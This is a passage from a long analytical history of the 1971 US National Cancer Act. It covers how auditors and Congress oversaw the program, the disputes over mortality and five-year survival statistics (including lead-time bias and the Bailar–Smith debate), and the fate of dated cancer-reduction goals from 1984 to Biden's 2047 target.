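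This arrangement had some advantages. Schmidt questioned the NCI's staff constantly, so they had to explain and defend their work more often than ever before. NIH officials also credited him with restraining the institute from seeking even more independence. But Schmidt had campaigned for the program and was now helping to run it, while he was also supposed to watch it on the president's behalf. He could question whether a contract was worth the money much more easily than he could ask whether the whole effort was failing.

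The Act required a national plan for the program. About 250 scientists met in 40 panels over four months, and their work filled seven volumes. NCI staff set the program's goal as finding ways to reduce cancer cases, illness and deaths but, like Congress, did not say by how much, so the goal gave overseers little to measure results against. Rettig found that the plan helped officials explain their work to Congress and the public, but managers hardly used it from day to day.

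### Auditors and Congress

The GAO could judge the cancer centers against a more definite goal. Congress had wanted them spread around the country so that most people would live within 120 miles of one. In early 1976 the GAO reported that the first 17 centers did not achieve this, because the NCI had chosen institutions that were already scientifically strong. The centers had also failed to become places where local doctors could see the latest methods, partly because the NCI had not given them clear guidelines.

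The auditors could reach these conclusions without knowing how to cure cancer. Rauscher claimed in 1991 that the centers and their outreach programs had since made good care available within 100 miles of home for 85% of Americans. An auditor can check the distance, though "good care" is open to interpretation. The GAO later examined the harder question of whether cancer survival statistics showed real progress.

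Congress had the most power over the program but used little of it when the law came up for renewal. Rettig describes the renewal hearings as cursory and uncritical. Members of Congress gained politically from supporting cancer research and expected to lose by criticizing it, and many had experienced cancer themselves or in their families. In the spring of 1976 the Senate rejected an attempt to abolish the bypass budget. An aide to Paul Rogers, the congressman who had written much of the Act, said "Cancer is carved in stone" in dismissing the idea of major changes the following year.

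Some scientists thought the program was too large for what anyone knew about the disease. Environmentalists wanted the NCI to put less into cures and more into identifying dangerous chemicals so that the government could restrict them. The institute's work on such chemicals got more attention after 1974, but the head of that program resigned in May 1976, complaining of too few staff and too much bureaucracy. His superiors blamed him for delays in publishing results. At Senate hearings the same year, Edward Kennedy examined the treatment of breast cancer and pressed the NIH to do more applied research.

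The clearest changes were in how the NCI awarded money. After the Zinder report, the institute tightened its review of all research contracts, not just those for virus research. Rauscher also told scientists that the share of grant and contract money going to grants had risen from half in 1972 to 55% in 1974. Critics could point to an unfair contract review and demand a better one, but nobody had specified what results the program should have produced by then.

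Rettig wanted Congress to conduct a full review for the Act's tenth anniversary, with its own staff and separate figures for each type of cancer. He suggested starting in 1978, so that the results would be ready when the program was due for renewal in 1981. But he doubted that Congress would see any advantage in it.

### Whether the open-ended goal protected the budget

A program that can never finish may be safe from closure. The NCI has lasted, and its 2025 appropriation was worth nearly four times as much as its 1971 appropriation, adjusted for consumer prices. Apollo's funding, by contrast, ended once NASA had done what Kennedy asked.

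But the NCI had already existed for 34 years when Nixon signed the Act, and other NIH institutes also work on diseases that nobody expects to eliminate soon. When the president proposed cutting the whole NIH by about 40% for 2026, Congress rejected the cuts for every institute. This suggests that general support for medical research protected the NCI at least as much as the promise to conquer cancer did. Having an unfinished job also didn't protect the institute from inflation. Its purchasing power fell by about a quarter twice, between 1977 and 1983 and between 2003 and 2015.

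The opposite claim is that a vague promise exposed the NCI to disappointment. In an August 1975 broadcast that Retro Report later reused, an NBC reporter said there was "little tangible to show for the money". The NCI's appropriation rose by 31% that year, 10% in 1976 and 7% in 1977, then fell behind inflation. The timing fits the claim, but high inflation was squeezing many public budgets.

Cancer's share of NIH funding is better evidence, because inflation affected every institute. Cancer received about 35% of the money for research institutes in 1976, and DeVita put its share at about 25% of the whole NIH budget in the 1980s. These percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that cancer's share fell. Disappointment may have been one reason. Congress may also have decided that the other institutes had been short of money for long enough, and Schmidt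 and Rauscher had argued that the rest of the NIH should grow too.

The disappointment came mainly from the campaign's more specific promises, such as a cure by 1976 and a success like the Moon landing. The Act promised neither, but it also set no smaller target, so the NCI had no agreed result to point to when those hopes failed. As late as June 1981, the NBC anchor John Chancellor reported that the program had been harder than splitting the atom or getting to the Moon.

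Otis Brawley, then the American Cancer Society's chief medical officer, told Retro Report that he wished the campaigners had presented cancer research as a long-term investment. He also thought people would not have supported it if they had known it would take 40, 50 or 60 years. If he was right about that, the exaggerated hopes brought in funding that lasted after the hopes themselves collapsed. Even at its low point in 1983, the NCI's appropriation was worth about 70% more than in 1971.

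## Whether deaths and survival show success against cancer

The larger budgets were supposed to save lives, and in the mid-1980s statisticians began to argue publicly about whether they had. Because the Act had set no target for reducing deaths, the NCI's defenders and critics could each choose the figures they trusted most, and they often drew opposite conclusions from the same records.

### Incidence, mortality and survival

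*Incidence* is the number of new cases doctors diagnose in a year, usually per 100,000 people. It depends partly on how many people have cancer and partly on how hard doctors look for it. In 1974 the public learned that the wives of the president and vice president had breast cancer, while a major screening campaign was under way. The reported incidence jumped for a single year, with no matching change in deaths.

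*Age-adjusted mortality* is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated for a fixed mix of ages. Statisticians average the death rates of all age groups, weighting each group by its share of a standard population. Without this adjustment, an aging country's cancer death rate would rise even if the risk at every age stayed the same.

*Five-year survival* is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Published figures usually give *relative* survival, which adjusts for deaths from other causes. If 60% of patients are alive after five years, compared with 80% of similar people in the general population, relative survival is 60 divided by 80, or 75%.

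### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Five-year survival has a serious weakness, because it is measured from diagnosis. GAO's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) illustrates this with an imaginary cancer that always kills ten years after it begins. Suppose 100 people develop it on January 1, 2000. If they wait for symptoms, doctors diagnose all of them six years later. Now suppose a screening program finds the tumor two years earlier in 60 of them, but treatment has no effect.

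| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed on January 1, 2004 | 0 | 60 |
| Patients diagnosed on January 1, 2006 | 100 | 40 |
| Patients alive five years after diagnosis | 0 | 60 |
| Five-year survival | 0% | 60% |
| Patients who die on January 1, 2010 | 100 | 100 |

If 60 of 100 patients are diagnosed with cancer two years earlier, five-year survival can rise from 0% to 60% even though every patient dies on the same day as before. Statisticians call this *lead-time bias*.

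Screening can also find tumors that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer live for five years. Doctors then also find harmless tumors in another 100 people, who all survive. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 70% (140 of 200), but 60 people still die. GAO treats this as a form of *length-time bias*.

Neither bias affects the death rate, which is measured across the whole population rather than only among diagnosed patients. But earlier diagnosis can save lives when treatment works better on small tumors. Higher survival is therefore ambiguous until someone checks whether the death rate has fallen too.

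In *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (2000), Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared changes in five-year survival with changes in death rates and incidence for 20 types of solid tumor. Between 1950 and the mid-1990s, five-year survival rose for all 20, but death rates fell for only 12 and rose for the other 8. Gains in survival had no correlation with changes in death rates but a moderate correlation with changes in incidence (0.49), as one would expect if doctors were finding more early or harmless tumors. Treatment may still have improved, since a cancer that becomes more common can kill more people even while doctors get better at treating it. But the result makes five-year survival very hard to defend as a measure of progress on its own.

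### Bailar and Smith's verdict in 1986

In May 1986 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an article that concluded, "we are losing the war against cancer." John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician who co-wrote it, already had a difficult relationship with cancer specialists. In the 1970s he had warned that an American screening program might be causing more breast cancers than it found. His warning frightened many women away from screening, but it also led the program to reduce its radiation doses.

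In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), Bailar and Smith used national death records from 1950 to 1982 and registry data on diagnosis and survival that began in 1973. They adjusted the death rates to the US population of 1980. Whether their figures show progress depends heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | Up 56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | Up 25% |
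| Age-adjusted mortality | 1962–1982 | Up 8.7% |
| Age-adjusted mortality without lung cancer | Since 1950 | Down 13% |
| Age-adjusted mortality without lung, stomach or cervical cancer | 1950–1980 | Down less than 1% |
| Age-adjusted incidence, white population | 1973–1981 | Up 8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival, white patients | 1973–1978 | From 46.8% to 49.2% |

Bailar and Smith chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined as the best single measure. It measures death, the outcome people fear most, is less affected by changes in diagnosis, and prevents anyone from selecting only the cancers that support their case. By this measure, cancer mortality in the country had risen slowly. They called 35 years of effort, focused largely on treatment, "a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention, even if that meant less research on treatment.

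The NCI had been using five-year survival to show its progress. Bailar and Smith pointed out that officials could report a rate close to 50% only by using relative survival and leaving out nonwhite patients. The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, nevertheless told a meeting of cancer researchers that month, "One half of all cancers are curable, and that's a fact."

### The replies to Bailar and Smith

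NCI officials replied that death rates were out of date. According to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986), Peter Greenwald, the head of the NCI's prevention division, had given 15 broadcast interviews by the day after the article appeared. He noted that 18% of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972. The other 82%, though, were diagnosed later. Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer die within two or three years of diagnosis, and that breast cancer, the main exception, caused only 9% of cancer deaths.

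The cancer specialist James Holland made a better version of the argument. In 1976, researchers first reported good results from adding chemotherapy to breast cancer surgery, and community doctors took time to adopt the treatment. Deaths up to 1982 were therefore little evidence of how well it worked, but they could still be evidence against the campaigners' promise that a cure was very close.

Critics also objected that lung cancer dominated the total. Bailar and Smith agreed that smoking caused nearly all of the rise in lung cancer deaths, but they saw no good reason to leave out the deadliest cancer. If treatment research had produced a cure for lung cancer, the death rate would have fallen however much people smoked. Their measure was therefore a fair test of whether the country had conquered cancer, but it couldn't reliably show whether treatment had improved at all, since more smoking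 could easily offset the effect of better care on the death rate.

The sharpest disagreement was about age. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, two epidemiologists at the University of Texas, found that cancer death rates fell between 1950 and 1980 in every age group under 50 that they listed. The rate fell by 31% among people aged 30 to 34, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000, but rose by 21% among those aged 65 to 69, from 597.6 to 722.7. They suspected that part of the rise among older people was an illusion, because doctors in 1950 had attributed more deaths to "senility" and other vague causes.

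Bailar and Smith replied that in absolute terms the rise among older people, 125 deaths per 100,000, was far larger than the fall of about 8 among younger people. Holland thought that curing a young person mattered much more than saving someone of 75. A scientist at the Food and Drug Administration proposed counting the years of life lost before age 65, and by that measure the toll from cancer had fallen 4.1% between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this would count some lives less than others and leave some out altogether. More data could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the program should value, a question Congress could have decided in 1971 but did not.

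### The 1987 audit

A House subcommittee had meanwhile asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to find out whether the reported gains in survival were real. The auditors examined 12 common cancers for the years 1950 to 1982 and asked three questions about each:

- Did the trends in new cases and deaths fit the reported gain in survival?
- Had doctors changed their methods in a way that should help patients live longer?
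- Had changes in diagnosis made the survival figures unreliable?

GAO accepted that survival had improved if the answers to at least two of its three questions supported that conclusion. To answer the second and third questions, it relied heavily on panels of specialists, usually from two cancer centers for each disease.

It concluded that patients were living longer with 11 of the 12 cancers, all except stomach cancer. Survival had improved dramatically for acute leukemia and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, but only slightly for most of the others. It had improved slowly for carcinomas, which make up the great majority of cases. Reported survival for prostate cancer had risen from 43% to 71%, but the auditors attributed much and perhaps most of that rise to the discovery of slow-growing tumors.

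GAO's method may still have been too generous. It counted a falling ratio of deaths to new cases as evidence of a real gain, but the ratio also falls when doctors find harmless tumors. GAO admitted in a footnote that this made the ratio only an approximation. Its finding of a "moderate" real improvement for prostate cancer is therefore doubtful.

The auditors declined to give an overall verdict. Many more patients were living longer than in 1950, but the gains were small relative to the total number of people with cancer, because the best results were in rarer cancers. The auditors thought that choosing between these two views was a matter of judgment.

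*GAO Draft Report Lukewarm On Cancer Survival Improvement* (The Cancer Letter, 1987) reports the NCI's response to the draft. The institute called the audit "opinion, not fact" and reasonably objected that GAO had never estimated how large the biases were. The NCI agreed to describe the biases in its future statistics, but it also dismissed them as "of almost academic interest", which is hard to reconcile with what Welch and his colleagues later found.

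The NCI also argued that clinical trials, not national survival figures, show what treatment can achieve. Trials are the best way to tell whether a drug works, but they do not show how many ordinary patients benefit. A second GAO audit, *Breast Cancer* (1989), looked at survival among younger women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a group for whom chemotherapy had been available since 1975. It found no detectable improvement and asked the government to find out why.

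### The peak of 1991 and the choice of a standard population

Cancer mortality stopped rising in 1991. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) extended the earlier analysis to 1994 and switched to the 1990 population as the standard. The death rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 in 1994. That was only 1.0% below the peak and still 6.0% higher than before the Act.

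Bailar and Gornik expected cancer death rates to keep falling because fewer people were smoking, but they still considered the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". They made an exception for children, whose death rates had fallen by about half since the 1970s entirely because of better treatment. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, so even curing every child with cancer would hardly have changed the national rate.

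The National Cancer Institute (1997) responded that its calculation the year before had shown a fall of 2.6%. At least part of the gap came from the choice of standard population. Rates were falling among people under 55 and had risen among older people, so the overall trend depended on the weight given to each group. Bailar and Gornik noted that officials had presented figures adjusted to the populations of 1940 and 1970, when Americans were younger on average.

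The choice of standard population can determine whether age-adjusted mortality rises or falls. Suppose that the death rate among younger people falls from 50 to 40 per 100,000, while the rate among older people rises from 1,000 to 1,050. In a standard population with 10% older people, the adjusted rate falls from 145 to 141. In one with 20% older people, it rises from 240 to 242. Both calculations are correct. Bailar and Gornik had a good reason to prefer the 1990 population, which was closest to the years they were studying, but age-adjusted mortality is not a completely neutral measure.

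### The American Cancer Society's figures for 2026

The decline that began in 1991 has since become too large for the choice of standard population to matter much. By 2023 the death rate was 34% below its peak, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cancer statistics, 2026* that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths. They calculated how many people would have died of cancer in each later year if death rates had stayed at their peaks, reached in 1990 for men and 1991 for women, then subtracted the actual deaths and added up the differences.

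Measuring from the 1991 peak gives the most favorable comparison. In Bailar and Gornik's figures, the 1991 rate was about 7% above the 1970 rate, so the death rate is now roughly 30% lower than just before the Act. The two calculations use different standard populations, so the 30% is inexact, but it is still a large improvement.

Five-year relative survival has also risen, from about half in the mid-1970s to 63% in the mid-1990s and 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Some of the biggest recent gains were in very deadly cancers. Survival rose from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 2% to 10% for lung cancer that had spread to distant organs. Among all patients whose cancer had spread this far, it rose from 17% to 35%.

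Average survival for a particular stage of cancer can rise even if nobody lives longer. Modern scans reveal small tumors in distant organs that doctors would once have missed, so some patients who would have been classed as "regional" are now classed as "distant." They are sicker than most regional patients but healthier than most distant ones, so moving them raises the average in both groups. GAO described this problem, called *stage migration*, in 1987. It cannot explain the gain for all myeloma patients taken together, and doctors do not routinely screen the public for that disease, so better treatment is the most likely reason.

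The number of cancer deaths is still growing. Siegel and colleagues expect 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, almost twice the 318,000 who died of it in 1968. Deaths have risen even though the death rate has fallen, because the population is larger and older. A hospital administrator planning for next year would care more about the number of patients than the death rate, and may see little sign of success.

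### Smoking, screening and treatment

Siegel and her colleagues attribute the decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but don't estimate each one's share. Katrina Goddard of the NCI and her colleagues estimated those shares for five cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate) in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (2024). They used statistical models to compare actual deaths with those expected if people had gone on smoking as before and screening and treatment had not advanced.

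"Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020" estimated that these efforts averted 5.94 million US deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer, and that prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of them. Lung cancer made up 3.45 million of the total, almost entirely because people smoked less. Better treatment was the main factor only for breast cancer, where it accounted for about three quarters of roughly one million averted deaths.

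This total for five cancers is larger than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million for all cancers because Goddard's models start earlier and assume that lung cancer deaths would have kept rising if smokers had not changed their habits. The society's method assumes only that death rates would have stayed at their peak. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened, so neither is a count like the number of deaths.

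The 80% share also depends on the choice of cancers. Four of the five have a widely used screening test, and the fifth, lung cancer, is most closely tied to smoking. The five exclude leukemia and lymphoma, where GAO found the most dramatic improvements in treatment. Treatment's share would probably be higher across all cancers, but it would need to be far higher to exceed smoking's.

### How much the Act can claim

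The National Cancer Act contributed little to the decline in smoking. In 1964, seven years before Nixon signed the Act, Surgeon General Luther Terry announced that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% that year to 11% in 2023. Otis Brawley of the American Cancer Society told Retro Report that the Act may have contributed less to the fall in cancer deaths than Terry's announcement did.

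Federal research officials also did not treat smoking as their main target. At a 1986 meeting of the NCI's prevention advisers, the epidemiologist Lewis Kuller called the NIH's spending on smoking "ridiculous considering the magnitude of the problem." Most of the other advisers appeared to agree that the NCI should do more about smoking.

The Act more plausibly contributed to some of the progress in treatment. DeVita wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that the Act's funding let the NCI expand its clinical trials and cancer centers. An editorial by Lara and Hershman (2026), published with the 2026 statistics under the same title, cites an estimate that the NCI's main trial network has added 14.2 million years to patients' lives since 1980, at a federal cost of $326 per year of life. That would be very good value, although the figure leaves out what patients and insurers paid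 for the treatments. Lara and Hershman both work at university cancer centers and were arguing for public research.

Even if the estimate is right, only part of the credit belongs to the Act. The NCI was already running trials in 1971, and Congress would probably have increased its budget somewhat anyway. *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) notes that survival has also improved in Britain and the Nordic countries. Those countries had no National Cancer Act, but their doctors could use American discoveries, just as American doctors used foreign ones. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that a country needed such a law to make progress, but it doesn't show that the American law achieved nothing.

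Excluding lung cancer, Goddard's models estimate about 2.5 million averted deaths. The Act plausibly helped prevent some of them, but the models cannot separate the research it funded from research that would have happened without it. The Act probably saved many lives, but it was probably not the main reason the death rate fell.

### How the public verdict changed

Journalists began to call the program a failure before anyone could have measured its results. In May 1975, CBS News reported that the American Cancer Society was responding to criticism that the war on cancer was "wasteful and ineffective." That August, a critical NBC report said that some doctors and scientists considered it "a costly error." The Act was less than four years old, and the critics were judging it by the quick cure its campaigners had promised.

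By the Act's 20th anniversary in 1991, Nixon had changed what counted as progress. He wrote that cancer was "not a single disease, susceptible of a single cure, but a Hydra-headed monster." He conceded that the death rate had "moderately increased" but said that survival had increased "dramatically". The death rate, which was the measure Bailar and Smith preferred, peaked that year.

Nixon was right about the biology, but his new description of cancer as many diseases also made the program much easier to defend. There is nearly always progress against at least one of many diseases, whereas a single cure either exists or does not. In their anniversary statements, Samuel Broder, the NCI's director, emphasized falling death rates among people under 65 and operations that spared patients' voices or bowels, while Arthur Upton, one of his predecessors, thought the most important result was the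 growth of knowledge. These were all real benefits, but nobody had said in advance that the program would be judged by them.

News reports tended to follow the latest study. In 1987 *Time* reported that the battle was going less well than federal officials had claimed, although GAO had found longer survival for 11 of 12 cancers. Ten years later, *USA Today* ran the headline "Billion-Dollar War on Cancer a Bust?" in response to Bailar and Gornik's article. Bailar suggested in one interview that two thirds of the NCI's budget should go to prevention, but when *The Cancer Letter* asked how he had arrived at that share, he called it a "rubber number". Less than a year later, in March 1998, NBC reported that the war was "not a lost cause" and that cancer deaths were starting to fall.

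In January 2026 Rebecca Siegel, who led the American Cancer Society's report, called 70% five-year survival a "stunning victory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She credited decades of research with turning many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease." GAO had warned Congress about the five-year survival measure in 1987, but by 2026 Siegel could also point to more than thirty years of falling death rates.

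## Dated cancer targets from 1984 to the Cancer Moonshot

Congress set no numerical targets or deadlines in the 1971 Act. Between 1984 and 2022, two directors of the NCI, the American Cancer Society and Joe Biden, first as vice president and then as president, set five dated goals for progress against cancer. Three of the goals were to halve the age-adjusted death rate, which anyone can check against national death records. The other two had no agreed measure of progress.

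| Set by | Target | Starting point | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI, 1984 | Halve the death rate | 1980 rate, later the rate projected for 2000 | 2000 | 3% to 4% below 1980 |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Halve the death rate | 1990 rate | 2015 | 26% below 1990 |
| NCI director Andrew von Eschenbach, 2003 | Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | None | 2015 | About 600,000 deaths a year |
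| Cancer Moonshot, 2016 | Ten years of progress in five | None | About 2021 | No agreed way to tell |
| President Biden, 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least 50% | 2022 rate | 2047 | Too early to judge |

### Half the death rate by 2000

Vincent DeVita, then the NCI's director, committed the institute on national television to halving cancer mortality by 2000. He thought doctors could do it with methods they already had, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed to 50 Percent Mortality Reduction by 2000* (1984).

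The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* describes the plan that National Cancer Institute (NCI) staff had prepared by June 1984 to halve the cancer death rate, from 168 per 100,000 in 1980 to 84 by 2000. Better treatment would provide 30 percentage points of the 50% reduction, less smoking 15 and healthier diets 5. Together these would prevent 288,000 deaths a year by 2000. The NCI wanted $1.445 billion for 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990.

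The Cancer Letter said this might be the first time an NIH institute had tied its budget request to a specific number of lives. It suggested that if the country missed the goal, people might be able to work out which parts of the plan had been underfunded and who was responsible. Nobody could have traced a failure to conquer cancer in this way. Congress gave the NCI less than it wanted, about $1.66 billion in 1990.

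In July 1985, however, the National Cancer Advisory Board approved a report that aimed to halve the death rate projected for 2000 instead of the 1980 rate, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*. The projection allowed for a continuing rise in lung cancer, so this was an easier target. If the rate would otherwise have risen by 10%, for example, a 45% fall from the 1980 level would have been enough. The new target was also harder to check, because nobody can observe what the death rate would have been without the program. Yet in 1986 DeVita still promised, in *The Next Fifteen Years*, to halve the rate "from the 1980 level."

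The NCI missed its target by so much that the choice of baseline hardly mattered. SEER, the institute's statistics program, puts the death rate at 205.9 in 1980 and 199.8 in 2000, a fall of 3%. These rates are higher than DeVita's because SEER adjusts them to the older population of 2000. A later review by the American Cancer Society put the fall at 4%.

Too little money cannot fully explain the shortfall. The planners had expected three fifths of the improvement to come from treatment, but Goddard later estimated that treatment accounted for only about a fifth of the deaths averted in five common cancers. Even allowing for the cancers she left out, the planners probably expected too much from treatment. They had also wanted no more than 15% of adults to smoke by 2000, but 25% still smoked in 1995.

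### An easier target for the same year

NCI officials saw the problem well before the 2000 deadline. In May 1992 The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals* reported that Alfred Haynes, who chaired the institute's prevention advisers, had called the objectives motivating but "wishful thinking." Peter Greenwald, who headed the prevention division, still thought it useful to have "something to shoot for" but expected only modest decreases in mortality during the 1990s.

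Greenwald also suggested that the NCI might adopt the health department's objectives instead of its own. The department's target for 2000 was 130 deaths per 100,000, measured on yet another scale, and the country reached it in 1995, according to a Healthy People 2000 progress review. SEER's rate that year was only about 3% below its 1990 peak. This small decline was enough to meet the department's target but left the NCI's almost entirely unmet. The NCI had a leading part in writing both targets.

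He had some good reasons to prefer the department's version. It put more emphasis on behavior such as smoking and made clear that many agencies and private groups shared the work. The NCI could not set cigarette taxes or stop farm subsidies for tobacco. But it could replace a hard target with an easy one eight years before the deadline, so neither target put much pressure on it.

### The American Cancer Society's review of its own goal

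In 1996 the board of the American Cancer Society challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Richard Wender, the society's chief cancer control officer, later explained how the target was set in an interview with MedPage Today, reposted by health-1newsworld as *Cancer mortality ACS adjusts its goals* (2016). Epidemiologists had gone through the cancers one at a time and concluded that applying everything doctors already knew would cut mortality by 40%, and that new discoveries could add another 10%. DeVita's planners had also assumed that most of the reduction in deaths could come from existing knowledge.

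*A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (Byers, Barrera and colleagues, 2006) examined the society's progress with nine years left. Wender recalled that at about the midpoint the society's leaders realized the country would probably get only halfway to the goal. They attributed this largely to 45 million Americans lacking health insurance, and the society spent $15 million on a campaign about the importance of coverage.

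They were right about the halfway point. Tim Byers, an epidemiologist at the University of Colorado, led a final review, which the American Cancer Society (2016) summarized in May. The cancer death rate was 26% lower in 2015 than in 1990, with a drop of 32% for men and 22% for women. The reviewers estimated the 2015 rate from the trend of the previous five years, but no plausible correction would have raised the overall decline to the 50% target.

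Results for individual cancers were more informative than the total:

| Cancer | Fall in men's death rate, 1990–2015 | Fall in women's death rate, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| All others | 13% | 17% |

These figures suggest that insurance was only part of the explanation. Women's lung cancer deaths fell so little mainly because women had been slower than men to give up smoking. The small falls in the last row suggest that many of the less common cancers lacked good methods of prevention, detection or treatment, and insurance cannot provide those methods.

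Byers and his coauthors called the result "a glass half full," which was generous, but they said plainly that the country had achieved only half of the goal. Although the society was reviewing its own goal, it could not easily have hidden the miss, because the 1996 wording specified both the starting point and the size of the fall.

The review also recommended that future goals be realistic and have a clear path to success. Three years later the American Cancer Society (2019) set a new goal of a 40% fall in the cancer death rate between 2015 and 2035. It chose the figure by applying the favorable trend among college graduates to everyone. The rate would have to fall by about 2.5% a year, almost as fast as the 2.7% required by the old goal, which had set a 50% fall over a longer period. The actual decline during that period was 1.2% a year. According to The ASCO Post, a magazine for cancer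 specialists, even a very favorable scenario for screening and risk factors such as smoking would lower the rate by only 33.5%, so the new goal still depends partly on better treatment.

### The end of suffering and death by 2015

On February 11, 2003, NCI director Andrew von Eschenbach told the National Cancer Advisory Board that his goal was "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015," as The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) reports. The deadline was twelve years away, and more than 500,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year.

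Von Eschenbach did not mean this target literally. If he had, it would have been the easiest of the five to check, because a single cancer death in 2016 would have shown that it had failed. In an interview for the NCI's website, Miller's *2015* (2003), he said that the goal did not mean curing cancer, and that doctors would eliminate some cancers and control others as chronic diseases, so that people would "live with -- not die from" them. He did not say how many cancers had to disappear, how long patients had to live or how anyone would measure suffering, so under the loosest reading the NCI could have claimed success for almost any improvement.

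He planned to speed up the passage from discovery to development to delivery through work in seven areas, such as early detection and clinical trials. Unlike DeVita's staff, he did not estimate how many deaths each part would prevent. He relied on the idea that knowledge was growing exponentially, and compared it to a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million by day 30. As evidence, he noted that the number of published cancer papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. The number of papers is a poor proxy for survival, and it had doubled only about every nine years, a pace at which it would have grown only two and a half times by 2015.

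In June 2003, members of the advisory board questioned NCI director von Eschenbach about his goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He replied that it was not "an unrealistic expectation," according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). The American Association for Cancer Research gave him a more sympathetic setting in which to defend the goal at its annual meeting in July, where its officials also thanked him for a $2 million subsidy, according to The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003).

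The NCI built a strategic plan around the 2015 goal, and in the budget request for which he wrote the introduction, von Eschenbach (2003) promised, "We will not fail!" The society's 2016 review is therefore too lenient on the institute when it says that no organization ever adopted the goal because there was no obvious way to reach it. Congress took the date seriously too. In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal five years early, as von Eschenbach recounted in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*. No one could meaningfully estimate the cost of reaching that goal, or of conquering cancer.

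Von Eschenbach said goodbye to the staff in March 2006, nine years before the 2015 target, in a message published by the National Cancer Institute. He later ran the Food and Drug Administration. In 2021 he told The ASCO Post, in *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, that it was rational to say "we can eliminate cancer as a threat to human life," but he gave no date.

### Ten years of progress in five

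Biden launched the Cancer Moonshot in 2016, during his last year as vice president. Its stated goal was to make a decade's worth of progress in five years, according to *Winning the War on Cancer Imperceptibly*, an essay from the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries. Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years (Medical Xpress, 2022), two years longer than the period set for the goal.

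The goal of making ten years' progress in five required a measure of progress and a normal rate to compare it with, but it came with neither. One possible measure is the death rate, which fell by 1.5% a year from 2008 to 2017, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. cancer death rate drops again*. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by 14%. Achieving the same reduction in five years would have required a fall of about 3% a year, well above even the record 2.2% fall between 2016 and 2017.

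This would still be an unfair test, because research that began in 2016 could hardly have affected many deaths by 2021. Scientists could reasonably have counted new drugs or completed trials instead, but each measure would have given a different answer, and nobody had chosen one in advance. When Biden relaunched the Moonshot, the White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) described the original mission simply as accelerating "the rate of progress." It left out the goal of doubling that rate, so it did not need to report whether the goal had been met.

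### What halving the rate by 2047 requires

Biden's second goal was much better defined. On February 2, 2022, he promised to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least 50 percent" over 25 years (White House fact sheet, quoted in Michigan Public 2022). He also promised to improve the experience of patients and their families, which has no comparable measure. He set up a "Cancer Cabinet" and called for more screening, but KFF Health News noted that the announcement included no additional spending.

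Halving the death rate in 25 years requires a decline of about 2.7% a year. If the rate falls by the same fraction *r* every year, then after 25 years it will be (1 − *r*)²⁵ of what it was. Setting this equal to one half gives *r* = 1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 0.027.

In 2017 the death rate was 29% below its 1991 peak, and in 2023 it was 34% below, which implies a recent fall of roughly 1.2% a year. Because both percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from about 1.0% to 1.5%. The table projects the death rate from 2022 at different rates of decline.

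| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Total fall by 2047 | Year the rate would halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Average, 2017–2023 | 26% | 2079 |
| 1.5% | Average, 2008–2017 | 31% | 2068 |
| 2.2% | Record year, 2016–2017 | 43% | 2053 |
| 2.7% | Required by the goal | 50% | 2047 |

The country would therefore have to roughly double its recent pace and keep that up for a generation. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian study of a similar goal by Banik, Ruan and colleagues, suggests how hard this would be. It estimates that current measures could prevent around 30% of cancer deaths by 2050, leaving a large gap for new discoveries to fill.

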